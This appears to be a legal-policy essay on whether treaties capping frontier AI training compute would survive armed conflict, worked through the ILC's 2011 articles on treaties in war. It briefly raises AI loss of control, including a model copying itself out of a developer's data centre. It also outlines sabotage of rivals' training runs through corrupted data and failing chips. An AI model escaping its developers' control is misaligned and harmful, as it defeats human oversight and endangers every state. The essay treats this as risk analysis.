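# AI treaties in wartime: whether limits on frontier AI would survive armed conflict, and how they would interact with humanitarian law

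## The question, the model agreement and the law involved

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to build them. Several researchers have proposed a treaty between states that would cap the computation used for any one model and place inspectors in data centres to check compliance. The question is whether such a treaty would still bind two member states that went to war with each other.

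A party would most want to drop the limits during a war. A government that thinks a stronger model could help it win has a reason to train one, and it will not want an enemy's inspectors in its data centres while it does. Its legal adviser would have to say whether it may go ahead. The treaty's drafters could settle that question in peacetime.

No treaty of this kind exists. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to talk, with a meeting due by November, according to the White House. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) described the result as a safety channel, which falls far short of a cap. In November, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026; roughly, "Five-year cycle of AI safety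 talks brought no progress") cited the view of a project called AI100 that rules are possible only if the United States and China cooperate.

### The drafts

The closest thing to a treaty text is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. The draft is meant to stop anyone building artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated in a conference paper of the same title that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

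The central limit is on training compute, the total computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A lower ceiling of 10²³ applies to post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. By the drafters' count, 50 to 100 existing models had already passed the main limit by mid-2025, and the lower ceiling is meant to prevent large modifications to them. Runs above 10²² FLOP need advance reporting and approval. These limits are low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the main limit.

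Because nobody can see a training run from outside, the draft also controls the chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared facility. Parties have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, with location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and must update it at least every 90 days.

The figure of 16 is based on how fast the chips can compute. If they use a low-precision number format and run at half their peak speed, as the drafters assume, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. Sixteen of them would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to avoid registration would be too slow to be worth using to cheat. With 100,000 H100s, however, a state could cross the prohibited line of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and complete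 a run a hundred times larger in about twelve days.

Inspection is continuous at declared sites. A party must also open a suspected site within 24 hours of a request for a challenge inspection, up to 20 times a year. The governing Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. A run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present.

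In a war between those two, neither could obtain a challenge inspection of the other without the other's vote. Taken literally, the approval rule would halt all mid-sized training on both sides as soon as the inspectors left. Article VII goes further and requires owners to switch off their chips if the technical body finds that it can no longer verify how the chips are being used. No belligerent, meaning a state taking part in an international armed conflict, is likely to do that.

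A second version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, keeps the same thresholds but replaces the two-power council with an international agency and a 15-seat council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority of the new council can order a challenge inspection, so one hostile member cannot block it.

The terms for leaving are also the same in both. The agreement has no end date. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject matter have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must give 12 months' notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months. During the 12 months, the departing state must surrender its large clusters and chip-making equipment to approved control or permanently disable them. Even after that, it can still be subject to what the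 draft calls Protective Actions.

The multilateral version has no clause stating whether its duties continue in armed conflict, and the coalition version's articles on disputes, force and withdrawal don't say either. This looks more like an oversight than a decision, since the multilateral text's annotators describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law".

Both texts discuss the use of force at length. Under Article XII a party may, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of any state that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state has joined. The other parties agree not to regard a measured strike as aggression. A strike by one party on another would be an armed conflict under the usual definition. Yet under the draft, the Council would review the strike afterwards and the coalition would certify that the dangerous work has stopped, which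 is possible only if the treaty's institutions are still running. The drafters presumably expected the agreement to survive such fighting, but they did not say so, and the inference hardly extends to a war over territory.

### The model agreement and three wars

Arguing about a draft that nobody has negotiated would tie the answers to its oddities. The worked example from here on is a plainer treaty, the model agreement, which keeps the parts that most proposals share:

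1. No party trains a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or lets anyone under its jurisdiction do so.
2. Each party registers every chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.
3. Inspectors have standing access to registered sites and can demand entry to suspected ones.
4. An international monitoring body keeps the register, sends the inspectors and reports violations.
5. A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice, on the "supreme interests" ground.

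The registration duty follows the scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), under which owners tell a central regulator what chips they have and where they keep them, and every sale requires a new entry. The withdrawal clause is ordinary arms-control language, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly the same one, with 90 days' notice. The model agreement leaves out the ban on research, the duty to dismantle on leaving and the clause on Protective Actions. Like the drafts, it has no clause on war. The parties include the United States, China and many, but not all, other states.

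Three situations will test it.

In scenario A, two parties fight each other, but each still has treaty relations with all the parties at peace. A state can stop sharing data with its enemy while still sharing it with everyone else, but it cannot exceed a compute cap towards its enemy alone, because a model above the cap is above it for every party.

In scenario B, a state outside the agreement attacks a party. The attacker never accepted the cap and may be training models that exceed it. The victim owes compliance with the cap to the other parties, which have done it no harm and may include its allies.

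In scenario C, a party that is not fighting supplies a belligerent with chips, computing time or AI services. Under the MIRI draft, chip sales to another party carry a presumption of approval and sales to a non-party carry a presumption of denial. The treatment of a chip sale would therefore depend on whether the belligerent had joined the treaty, a distinction the law of neutrality does not make.

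Armed conflict here means resort to armed force between states, or protracted fighting between a government and organised armed groups. Caflisch, in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, a note for the United Nations by an emeritus professor of international law, traces the wording to the *Tadić* case before the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. He adds that an occupation or a blockade counts even if nobody fires a shot, and that a typical civil war should not, in principle, affect a state's treaties, which is why none of the three scenarios is a civil war. Blockades matter in practice because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues treat Taiwan as a membership problem, and suggest that it adhere to the agreement without signing it, through formal arrangements or declarations, much as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A Chinese blockade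 that drew in the American navy would turn this membership problem into scenario A.

### How a treaty stops binding

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the general rules on how treaties bind and end. A legal adviser has to distinguish three terms.

Suspension temporarily releases parties from performing a treaty that stays in force. Termination ends a treaty for all its parties. Withdrawal is one party's exit from a treaty that continues for the others. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which remained in force for the other parties, but according to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise that exit as legitimate. In a bilateral treaty, withdrawal and termination have much the same effect. When the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia in 2019, citing Russian violations, Russia had no remaining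 party to be bound to.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, parties can terminate or withdraw from a treaty as its own provisions allow, or at any time if all the parties consent. The Convention also has some narrower grounds, including a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62. A state that trains a larger model without a valid ground for leaving remains bound by the treaty and is in breach of it, and the other parties can hold it responsible.

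For most treaties, suspension is the mildest of the three. Two states that suspend an air-services agreement during a war can resume flights afterwards. But if a compute cap is suspended, a state can train a model within days and still have it when the obligation resumes. At the speeds worked out above, a short suspension could give a well-equipped state most of what it would gain by withdrawing. Unless the state has a duty to delete what it trained during the suspension, it would keep that gain after the cap applies again.

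The Vienna Convention does not settle whether war itself, apart from these ordinary grounds, releases a state from a treaty. Under Article 73, its provisions do not prejudge any question about a treaty that arises from the outbreak of hostilities between states. According to Caflisch, the negotiators mentioned the subject without dealing with it. The Convention therefore supports neither a warring state's claim that fighting has freed it from the cap nor its opponent's claim that fighting makes no difference. Both have to rely on the treaty's text, on what states and courts have done, and on the 18 non-binding draft articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2011.

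### Four bodies of law

Treaty law determines whether the cap survives. Three other bodies of law apply once a war begins, and people often confuse them.

The law on resorting to force governs whether a state may fight. Its main source is the UN Charter, which bans the use of force between states except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties fight and whom they must spare, and it applies equally to the attacker and the victim. Neutrality law sets the rights and duties of states that take no part in an international armed conflict.

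In scenario A, a missile strikes a registered data centre with inspectors inside. The Charter determines whether the attacker had any right to use force. Humanitarian law determines whether the building was a lawful target and whether the attacker took enough care for the inspectors and other civilians. If the chips came from a third country during the war, neutrality law determines whether that country should have allowed their export. These three bodies of law don't settle whether the state that owned the data centre still had a duty to keep its training runs below 10²⁴ FLOP, a cap it could breach even as the innocent victim of aggression.

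Article XII of the MIRI draft mixes questions of UN Charter law and humanitarian law. It presents pre-emptive strikes as self-defence, which the Charter governs, and under Article 103 of the Charter a state's Charter obligations prevail over those under any other agreement. It also has parties minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Humanitarian law is stricter, and two states cannot relax it by agreeing to weaker wording.

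When two of these bodies of law cover the same conduct, lawyers use *lex specialis*, the principle that a more specific rule either guides the interpretation of a more general one or displaces it. A peacetime treaty still binds in war if humanitarian law only guides its interpretation, but not if humanitarian law displaces it.

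## Deciding which AI limits need to hold during war

A continuity clause keeps a treaty duty binding in war, and drafters can attach one to any duty in the model agreement. Each clause makes cautious governments less likely to sign, so drafters need to know which duties justify one.

The case for making AI limits strictest in wartime, when governments least want to keep them, is that governments develop technology less carefully when they feel threatened. Engineers cut testing short because a weapon that arrives late may be useless. Officials keep the work secret, so nobody outside learns from the accidents. Budgets grow, and each side fears that the enemy is ahead because it can't see the other's progress. With most weapons, the resulting mistakes hurt mainly the states at war, but a frontier model that escaped its developers' control could harm neutral countries just as badly.

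Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials in an AI race could come to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of their own system if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb programme supports much of this. The US Army took charge of it in the summer of 1942. When President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, he said the country had spent two billion dollars on the programme. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost at 0.4% of American GDP. Most members of Congress who voted for the money did not know what it was for.

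The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators in Europe had established that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, but almost none of his colleagues followed, and the work did not slow down.

The Manhattan Project tested its plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. It never tested the uranium bomb that fell on Hiroshima three weeks later, partly because the designers trusted its simpler mechanism and partly because they had little uranium to spare. In September 1944 an explosion at a uranium-enrichment plant in Philadelphia killed two men, and the Army kept the cause secret.

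There is also some evidence of care. Scientists feared that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, asked the physicist Arthur Compton how large a risk would be acceptable, and Compton answered three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead. So people in a wartime programme could still set a strict limit, although a handful of them chose it in secret on behalf of everyone else.

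### Military AI in Ukraine and Iran

Current wars provide much more evidence about how armies use AI than about how anyone trains it. In Ukraine, poor reliability has given drone makers a military reason for caution. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. This reason for caution will weaken as the systems improve.

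The American war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how fast a military can strike when its software is good enough. Palantir's Maven Smart System lets staff plan strikes in one program and reduces hours or days of work to minutes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

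One of the first sites hit was a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Accounts differ on who or what was at fault. Bloomberg's sources, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), said that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead, saying that reviewers working from outdated information had little reason to doubt the target.

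Both accounts trace the error at Minab to an old database record that nobody corrected. They differ mainly over whether speed and trust in the software made a check less likely. Maven's accuracy at identifying objects has little bearing on Minab, because the error was in that record. Its accuracy was about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from a 2024 report cited by Air Force Times.

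The evidence on secrecy is stronger. Investigators gave their findings to US Central Command in April, according to KEYT, an American television station, and an official said the later delay was due to the need for further examination. The Pentagon had still not published the findings by 23 October. By then it had announced a new programme for AI agents, The Decoder reported, so the military was extending its use of AI before outsiders could read what had gone wrong. The model agreement would not have prevented any of this, because it limits the training of models, not their military use.

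### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. government accepted two limits on its use of an AI model and later disputed them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, officials told the company to allow "all lawful uses".

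In a memo of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth made that demand general policy for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. He told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to treat the risk of moving too slowly as greater than that of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its makers intend. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release.

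Seven weeks before the war with Iran, competition had already produced the attitudes that, according to the argument, result from war. A treaty rule that takes effect only when fighting breaks out may therefore come too late.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and said the Pentagon had declined an offer of joint research to improve them. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk.

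The courts have since divided. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the measure in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial control over how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". In August, the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under a different statute by two votes to one, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

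The parallel with a treaty is imperfect, because Hegseth objected partly that a supplier would hold a veto over the military, whereas the state itself accepts a treaty cap. But the California court also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The parties to a compute cap would be in much the same position once inspectors left.

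### The case against wartime limits

A government fighting for survival has good reasons to reject a cap. Suppose two parties are at war, as in scenario A, and neither can inspect the other. If the enemy secretly trains a larger model and uses it to break into military networks, the state that complied may lose the war, and no later ruling will return its territory. If both cheat, neither gains an advantage. Breaking the cap therefore looks safer whatever the enemy does. In scenario B, the attacker is outside the agreement, so the cap would restrain only the victim.

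Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar objection to any moratorium on AI development. Militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and without verification each side would assume that the other was working in secret. Scher and colleagues partly agree, conceding that the verification methods in their own draft can detect hidden violations but cannot prevent open ones.

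Defence ministries would think of all this before their governments signed. A government that expects to break a rule in wartime might refuse to join, or it might join and keep some of its chips off the register from the start. Either way, insisting on an absolute cap could mean losing the peacetime limits too.

This argument is stronger if a larger model could change a war's outcome in time. Under the cap, a belligerent can still run every model it already has on as many chips as it owns, and gives up only the next generation. That may be a small sacrifice in a war of a few weeks, since forces also need time to adopt a new system, but it could be a very large one in a war of several years. The argument also assumes that a larger model is safe for the state that builds it. If it isn't, a state that matches its enemy's breach creates a second source of the same danger.

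War may also reduce the temptation by leaving developers short of what they need. In 1942 the German army gave up control of Germany's nuclear programme after concluding that a bomb would not arrive in time to affect the war. The Manhattan Project built a bomb before the war ended, but even it ran short of copper and had to borrow more than 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind its magnets.

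More recent evidence comes from countries well behind the AI frontier. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT workers, a tenth of the total, had left the country. President Zelensky said in June 2024 that Russian strikes had destroyed nine gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, equal to half of the previous winter's peak demand. A war over Taiwan would directly disrupt the supply of AI chips.

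Shortages like these would do more to slow frontier AI development than to keep states under the cap, because a well-equipped state could exceed it within hours using chips it already owns.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect restraint to come from threats. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that builds a vastly superior AI endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system, since a state in control could dictate to them. Rivals will therefore disable the project before it is finished. Every government can foresee this, so none should try to build such a system.

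The available attacks escalate in stages. Spies first read the developers' messages. Saboteurs can then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly. The next stages are open cyberattacks on data centres, physical strikes on them or their power plants, and finally threats against unrelated assets. The three authors think this situation is already the default, since no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground takes three to five times as long.

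"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states should maintain the arrangement deliberately. It recommends that governments make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. The scheme therefore needs some of the same transparency as the model agreement.

Deterrence through the threat of sabotage looks least stable in a crisis. Training runs sometimes fail on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as useful cover for sabotage. But a government whose training run collapsed just before a war could not tell a software fault from an attack, and might retaliate for an accident. Once fighting starts, the threat deters much less, because the enemy may attack the data centres anyway. A government that expects to lose them soon has a reason to finish its training run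 before that happens.

The precedents are also mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

### Ranking the duties

If neither threats nor shortages can replace the cap, drafters have to choose what to protect. That choice depends mainly on whether the parties could repair the damage after the war and whether a belligerent can keep performing the duty without its enemy's help. The ranking includes a ban on dangerous capabilities, such as AI that can do AI research by itself. The model agreement has no such ban, but negotiators might well add one.

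| Rank | Duty | What its loss in war would cost | Could the parties repair it? | Can a belligerent perform it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute cap | Larger models, with risks for every state | Hardly, since copies may survive | Yes |
| 2 | Dangerous-capability bans | Systems built for the most harmful uses | Hardly | Yes, but others could rarely confirm it |
| 3 | Chip registration | A reliable count of the world's chips | Partly, after a long search | Yes |
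| 4 | Inspection | Proof that anyone is complying | Yes, if the register survives | No |
| 5 | Information sharing | Early warning and some trust | Mostly | Yes, at a risk to its own sites |

The cap belongs above the capability bans, even though the bans target the harm itself. As Scher and colleagues point out, developers cannot reliably predict when a system will acquire a dangerous ability, so a state that gives up the cap may break the bans without intending to. In a long war the order could change. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had once taken about 8 × 10²⁵, and a state could become far more dangerous while respecting the cap.

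Registration ranks above inspection because inspectors who return after a war need to know where to look. If each belligerent has kept its records up to date, inspectors can compare the chips they find with those listed. Without those records, a state could hide several years of purchases. Losing inspection does less lasting damage, although it increases the suspicion that makes each side want to break the cap.

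Belligerents can suspend routine information sharing with the least harm, and some of that information would reveal the locations of data centres to the enemy. Warnings about accidents are an exception, because if a model copied itself out of one side's data centre, the other side would need to know within hours. Militaries can take far longer than that to disclose information. Eight months after the Minab air strike, the Pentagon had yet to publish its findings about it.

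## Applying the International Law Commission's articles step by step

The model agreement has no clause on war, so a legal adviser cannot look up which of its duties would survive one. The most detailed guidance for such a gap is in the International Law Commission's 2011 articles (the ILC articles). They set out an order for the adviser's questions but leave some of them open.

### Origin and status

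Well into the nineteenth century, states generally held that war ended every treaty between the enemies. Lawyers later abandoned that view without agreeing on a replacement. Brownlie (2005), a British lawyer whom the Commission had appointed to prepare the first drafts, described four competing theories in *First report on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties* and called the thinking "relatively unsophisticated and incoherent". The oldest theory is that war is a return to anarchy and no treaty survives it. The second is that a treaty survives if it is compatible with the fighting. The third is that survival depends on what the parties intended when they made the treaty. The last is that states which have given up the right to start wars should not be able to end their treaties by starting one.

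The starting rule of the ILC articles comes from *The Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* (1985), a resolution of the Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars. Under its Article 2, the outbreak of an armed conflict does not by itself (*ipso facto*) end or suspend treaties between the enemies. Members adopted this article by 33 votes to one, with nine abstentions. Brownlie attributed the opposition to a misunderstanding. Some members probably thought the rule meant that war could never end a treaty, when it means only that war does not end treaties automatically.

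The Commission began work in 2004, adopted a first version in 2008 and sent it to governments for comment. Lucius Caflisch took over from Brownlie in 2009 and finished the articles in 2011. That December the UN General Assembly took note of them, which did not make them binding. It discussed them again in 2014 and 2017 but did not turn them into a convention. In *Note on the recommendation to be made to the General Assembly*, Caflisch (2011) had advised against calling a conference at once, because a failed conference could discredit the articles and because states may not want to accept rules, before a war, about what happens to their treaties. Anyone proposing a wartime clause for an AI agreement will meet the same reluctance.

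The articles therefore bind a state only where they match customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as law. Article 3 has the strongest claim to be custom, and in 2020 the arbitrators in *Guris v Syria*, the first international tribunal to apply the articles, treated it as such. Zrilič (2022), in *Armed Conflicts and the Law of Treaties*, argues that other parts, notably the annex and the duty to give notice, go further than custom. Caflisch himself conceded that Articles 1 to 7 and the annex, the core provisions for determining whether a treaty survives, were controversial.

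### The questions in order

Article 3 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) states the general principle. An adviser then works through Articles 4 to 7 in order of priority, moving on if the earlier ones give no clear answer.

Under Article 3, an armed conflict does not *ipso facto* end or suspend a treaty, whether the treaty is between enemies or between a belligerent and a state at peace. This rule is weaker than a presumption that treaties continue. The International Law Commission's first version, *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, described its core articles as reflecting such a presumption. By 2011 the Commission's members had decided against one, partly because it might not match existing law. They also feared that they would have to set out the exceptions, and that lawyers would draw unintended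 conclusions from whatever they left out.

So a state defending the compute cap can argue that war alone has not ended it, but needs other reasons to show that the cap still applies. The default favors that state, though, because, as Caflisch explains, a treaty continues to apply until a party gives notice that it intends to stop applying it.

Under Article 4, a treaty's own provisions on how it operates in war apply first. The model agreement has none, so the adviser turns to Article 5 and the ordinary rules of interpretation. The adviser reads the treaty's words in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, and may check the result against the negotiating record. Brownlie's 2005 draft would instead have relied on what the parties intended when they concluded the treaty. The Commission rejected that test, partly because drafters rarely leave any sign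 of what they intended for wartime.

Interpreting the model agreement provides some evidence about whether it would stay in force during war, but does not settle the question. The cap protects every party from systems that could escape control, and that purpose remains in wartime. The agreement also lets a party withdraw on "supreme interests" grounds with 12 months' notice, so the parties arguably foresaw security emergencies and chose a slow exit. An opponent would reply that this clause covers only permanent withdrawal, and that the parties may have assumed they could suspend the agreement in wartime.

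Article 6 then adds factors from outside the text. These include the treaty's subject matter, object and purpose, content and number of parties, as well as the war's territorial extent, scale, intensity and duration. The list is not exhaustive, and the Commission gives the factors no fixed weights. It does say that, as a matter of policy, states should limit the effect on treaties with many parties that are not at war, which favours the model agreement's survival. The intensity of a war between great powers would probably count against its survival. The effect of a long war is less clear, because it increases both the military value of a larger model and the time in which such a model could do harm.

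Under Article 7, the adviser can also consult an annex of twelve kinds of treaty whose subject matter implies that they continue, in whole or in part. Eight cover the law of armed conflict, international criminal justice, diplomatic and consular relations, human rights, the environment, watercourses, aquifers, and the peaceful settlement of disputes. The other four are treaties of friendship, commerce and private rights; treaties that create permanent regimes such as boundaries; multilateral law-making treaties; and the founding treaties of international organisations.

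Arms control treaties are not on the list. Because the list is only indicative, the omission creates no presumption against their survival, but it removes the easiest argument that the model agreement would survive.

The Commission describes the effect of its list of treaties as a set of "rebuttable presumptions", meaning starting assumptions that contrary evidence can overturn, but it does not say how much evidence that would take. It drew the list from the views of several generations of writers and from state practice, mainly American, and it admitted that governments were unlikely to supply much more. A tribunal might give such a presumption real weight, but a defence ministry could more easily dismiss it during a war.

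### Which kind of treaty is the model agreement?

The cap fits best as a multilateral law-making treaty. The Commission takes its definition from Arnold McNair, a British judge and treaty scholar. On this definition, such a treaty creates rules for the parties' future conduct without creating an international regime, status or system. The cap is such a rule, but the register and the inspections look more like a regime, so the label suits them less well. The category can include political commitments such as a limit on AI, since McNair's examples include the 1928 Pact of Paris, in which states renounced war.

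Even so, placing the cap in this category might protect it less than the category's name suggests. The Commission supports the category with letters that the American and British governments wrote in January 1948 about technical and non-political conventions. Both governments held that the Second World War had not ended these treaties, but that enemies had not been bound by them towards each other until peace returned. The American government added that the treaties had stayed in force between belligerents and neutral parties. If the cap followed that pattern in a war between the United States and China, the two countries would still owe it to every other party, but not to each other.

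The agreement that sets up the monitoring body belongs in a different category, as the founding treaty of an international organisation. The Commission concluded that war does not generally affect such treaties, and it found little evidence of contrary practice in modern times. The organisation's own rules still determine whether belligerents continue to participate and whether some activities stop.

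The Institute of International Law's resolution would seem to let the cap survive simply because it is in the same treaty as the monitoring body, since under Article 6 war does not affect a treaty that establishes an organisation. The Commission is more cautious, noting that the implication of survival sometimes covers only particular provisions. On that approach, the body, its staff and its existing records would continue, but the cap would need its own justification. The ILC articles would not cover separate access agreements between the monitoring body and each party, because the Commission left out treaties between states and organisations.

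A compute cap could be classed as an environmental treaty only by analogy, because one state's breach can harm all the others, as with a limit on pollution. The analogy adds little, since the support for environmental treaties continuing in wartime is itself thin. The Commission acknowledged that states did not agree on whether all such treaties apply during armed conflict, and it found that a 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice gave only "general and indirect support" to its presumption that they do.

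The agreement might also count as a permanent regime, like the treaties that made Switzerland permanently neutral. McNair thought such treaties survived war, even though they were plainly political, because their object was to create a lasting status. But a party to the model agreement can withdraw, which is hard to reconcile with permanence.

If none of these labels fits, no presumption applies and the adviser turns to Article 6. An opponent of the cap would go further and call it a political treaty. Zrilič reports wide agreement that political treaties, which writers say include disarmament and non-aggression pacts, generally end when war begins because they depend on normal relations between the parties. The Commission's commentary on Article 3 also accepts that war may end political treaties and those "incompatible with national policy in time of war", and a government that believes the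 cap could make it lose the war will use that wording.

The main judgment that the Commission quotes on political treaties, from 1929, refers to treaties of friendship and alliance. War between the parties defeats the purpose of an alliance, but a compute cap would still serve its purpose, since a model that escaped control would threaten both enemies and every other state. This is a good reason not to classify the cap as a political treaty, but no authority has yet accepted it for a treaty like this one. The cap's best chance of surviving war is to be classified as a law-making treaty, which gives it a modest presumption of survival.

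### Notice, partial suspension and revival

A belligerent that intends to stop performing its treaty obligations must notify the other parties or the depositary (the office that handles the treaty's formal documents). Under Article 9, the notice takes effect when the other parties receive it. This is much faster than withdrawing under the model agreement's withdrawal clause, so a government in a hurry would invoke the armed conflict instead.

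Any party can object within a "reasonable time". If one does, the states must seek a settlement through negotiation, arbitration or other peaceful means, and the Commission treats the question as open until they reach one. The commentary implies that the notifying state should wait, because it allows that state to go ahead if nobody objects. According to the UN Secretariat's *Topical summary of the discussion held in the Sixth Committee* (2012), some delegates in the General Assembly's legal committee complained that the articles neither defined a reasonable time nor dealt adequately with the consequences of an objection.

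These gaps are small for most treaties, but a well-equipped state could finish a training run far above the cap within days. The ordinary procedure under the Vienna Convention normally allows at least three months for objections, so the state would have its model before that period ended, whatever an arbitrator later decided.

Suspension normally covers the whole treaty. Under Article 11, a state can suspend some clauses alone only if they are separable in their application, if they were not an essential basis of the other parties' consent, and if it would not be unjust to continue with the rest. Suppose a belligerent wants only to keep inspectors out of its data centres. The cap can operate without inspections, so the clauses are separable. But the other parties will say they would never have accepted a cap they could not verify. If they are right, the belligerent must either keep admitting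 inspectors or claim to suspend the whole treaty, including the cap.

The Commission included Article 11 to moderate the effects of war on treaties, but here it could make them worse. Drafters can avoid this by including terms on partial suspension in the treaty, because those terms override the article.

Article 10 preserves duties that a state also owes outside the treaty. Customary law does not limit training compute, so the article would preserve almost none of the cap.

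Under Article 12, a state also loses its right to suspend if, knowing the facts, it expressly agrees that the treaty continues or behaves in a way that amounts to accepting this. A belligerent that kept updating its register for a year might lose the right this way. To avoid that, its lawyers could attach a statement reserving its position to every update, or they could advise it to stop cooperating early, which would be worse for everyone else. One delegate in the legal committee thought tacit consent was hard to apply in wartime. The Commission advises states to avoid committing themselves until the war's effects on the treaty are reasonably clear.

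Article 13 sets different rules for restoring ended and suspended treaties after a war. The parties can revive an ended treaty only by agreement. In the 1947 peace treaty with Italy, for example, each Allied power had six months to notify Italy of the treaties it wished to revive. A suspended treaty can resume at the request of one party, because the wartime factors that justified the suspension no longer exist. At least one delegate objected that resumption should also require agreement. The Institute of International Law had urged resumption "as soon as possible", while the Commission left the timing to be decided case by case. Neither text requires a state to give up what it made during the suspension.

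Article 8 confirms that enemies may also make agreements during a war, and they regularly do so for armistices and prisoner exchanges. Washington and Beijing could agree through a neutral government to keep the cap and suspend the inspections. That would solve the separability problem, provided the other parties did not object.

### Scenario A

Suppose the United States and China have been at war for three months, and each asks its lawyers whether it may train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP. Who started the war matters under Articles 14 to 16, which favour a state defending itself over an aggressor, but the basic test comes first. If a tribunal accepted that the duties are separable, the likely answers would be these:

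| Duty | Between the two enemies | Towards the parties at peace |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | No clear answer | Probably continues |
| Chip registration | Probably suspended for data that would reveal targets | Probably continues |
| Inspection | Probably suspended for inspectors who are enemy nationals | Arguable for inspectors from neutral states |
| Monitoring body | Survives | Survives |

A 2005 decision about pensions gives some support to the answer on enemy inspectors. As Zrilič recounts, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held that war had suspended Ethiopia's duty to pay pensions to former employees who had become Eritreans. The commissioners thought it unreasonable to presume that Ethiopia had agreed to make large payments to an enemy and its nationals during a war. It is even less reasonable to presume that a state agreed to show an enemy where its data centres are.

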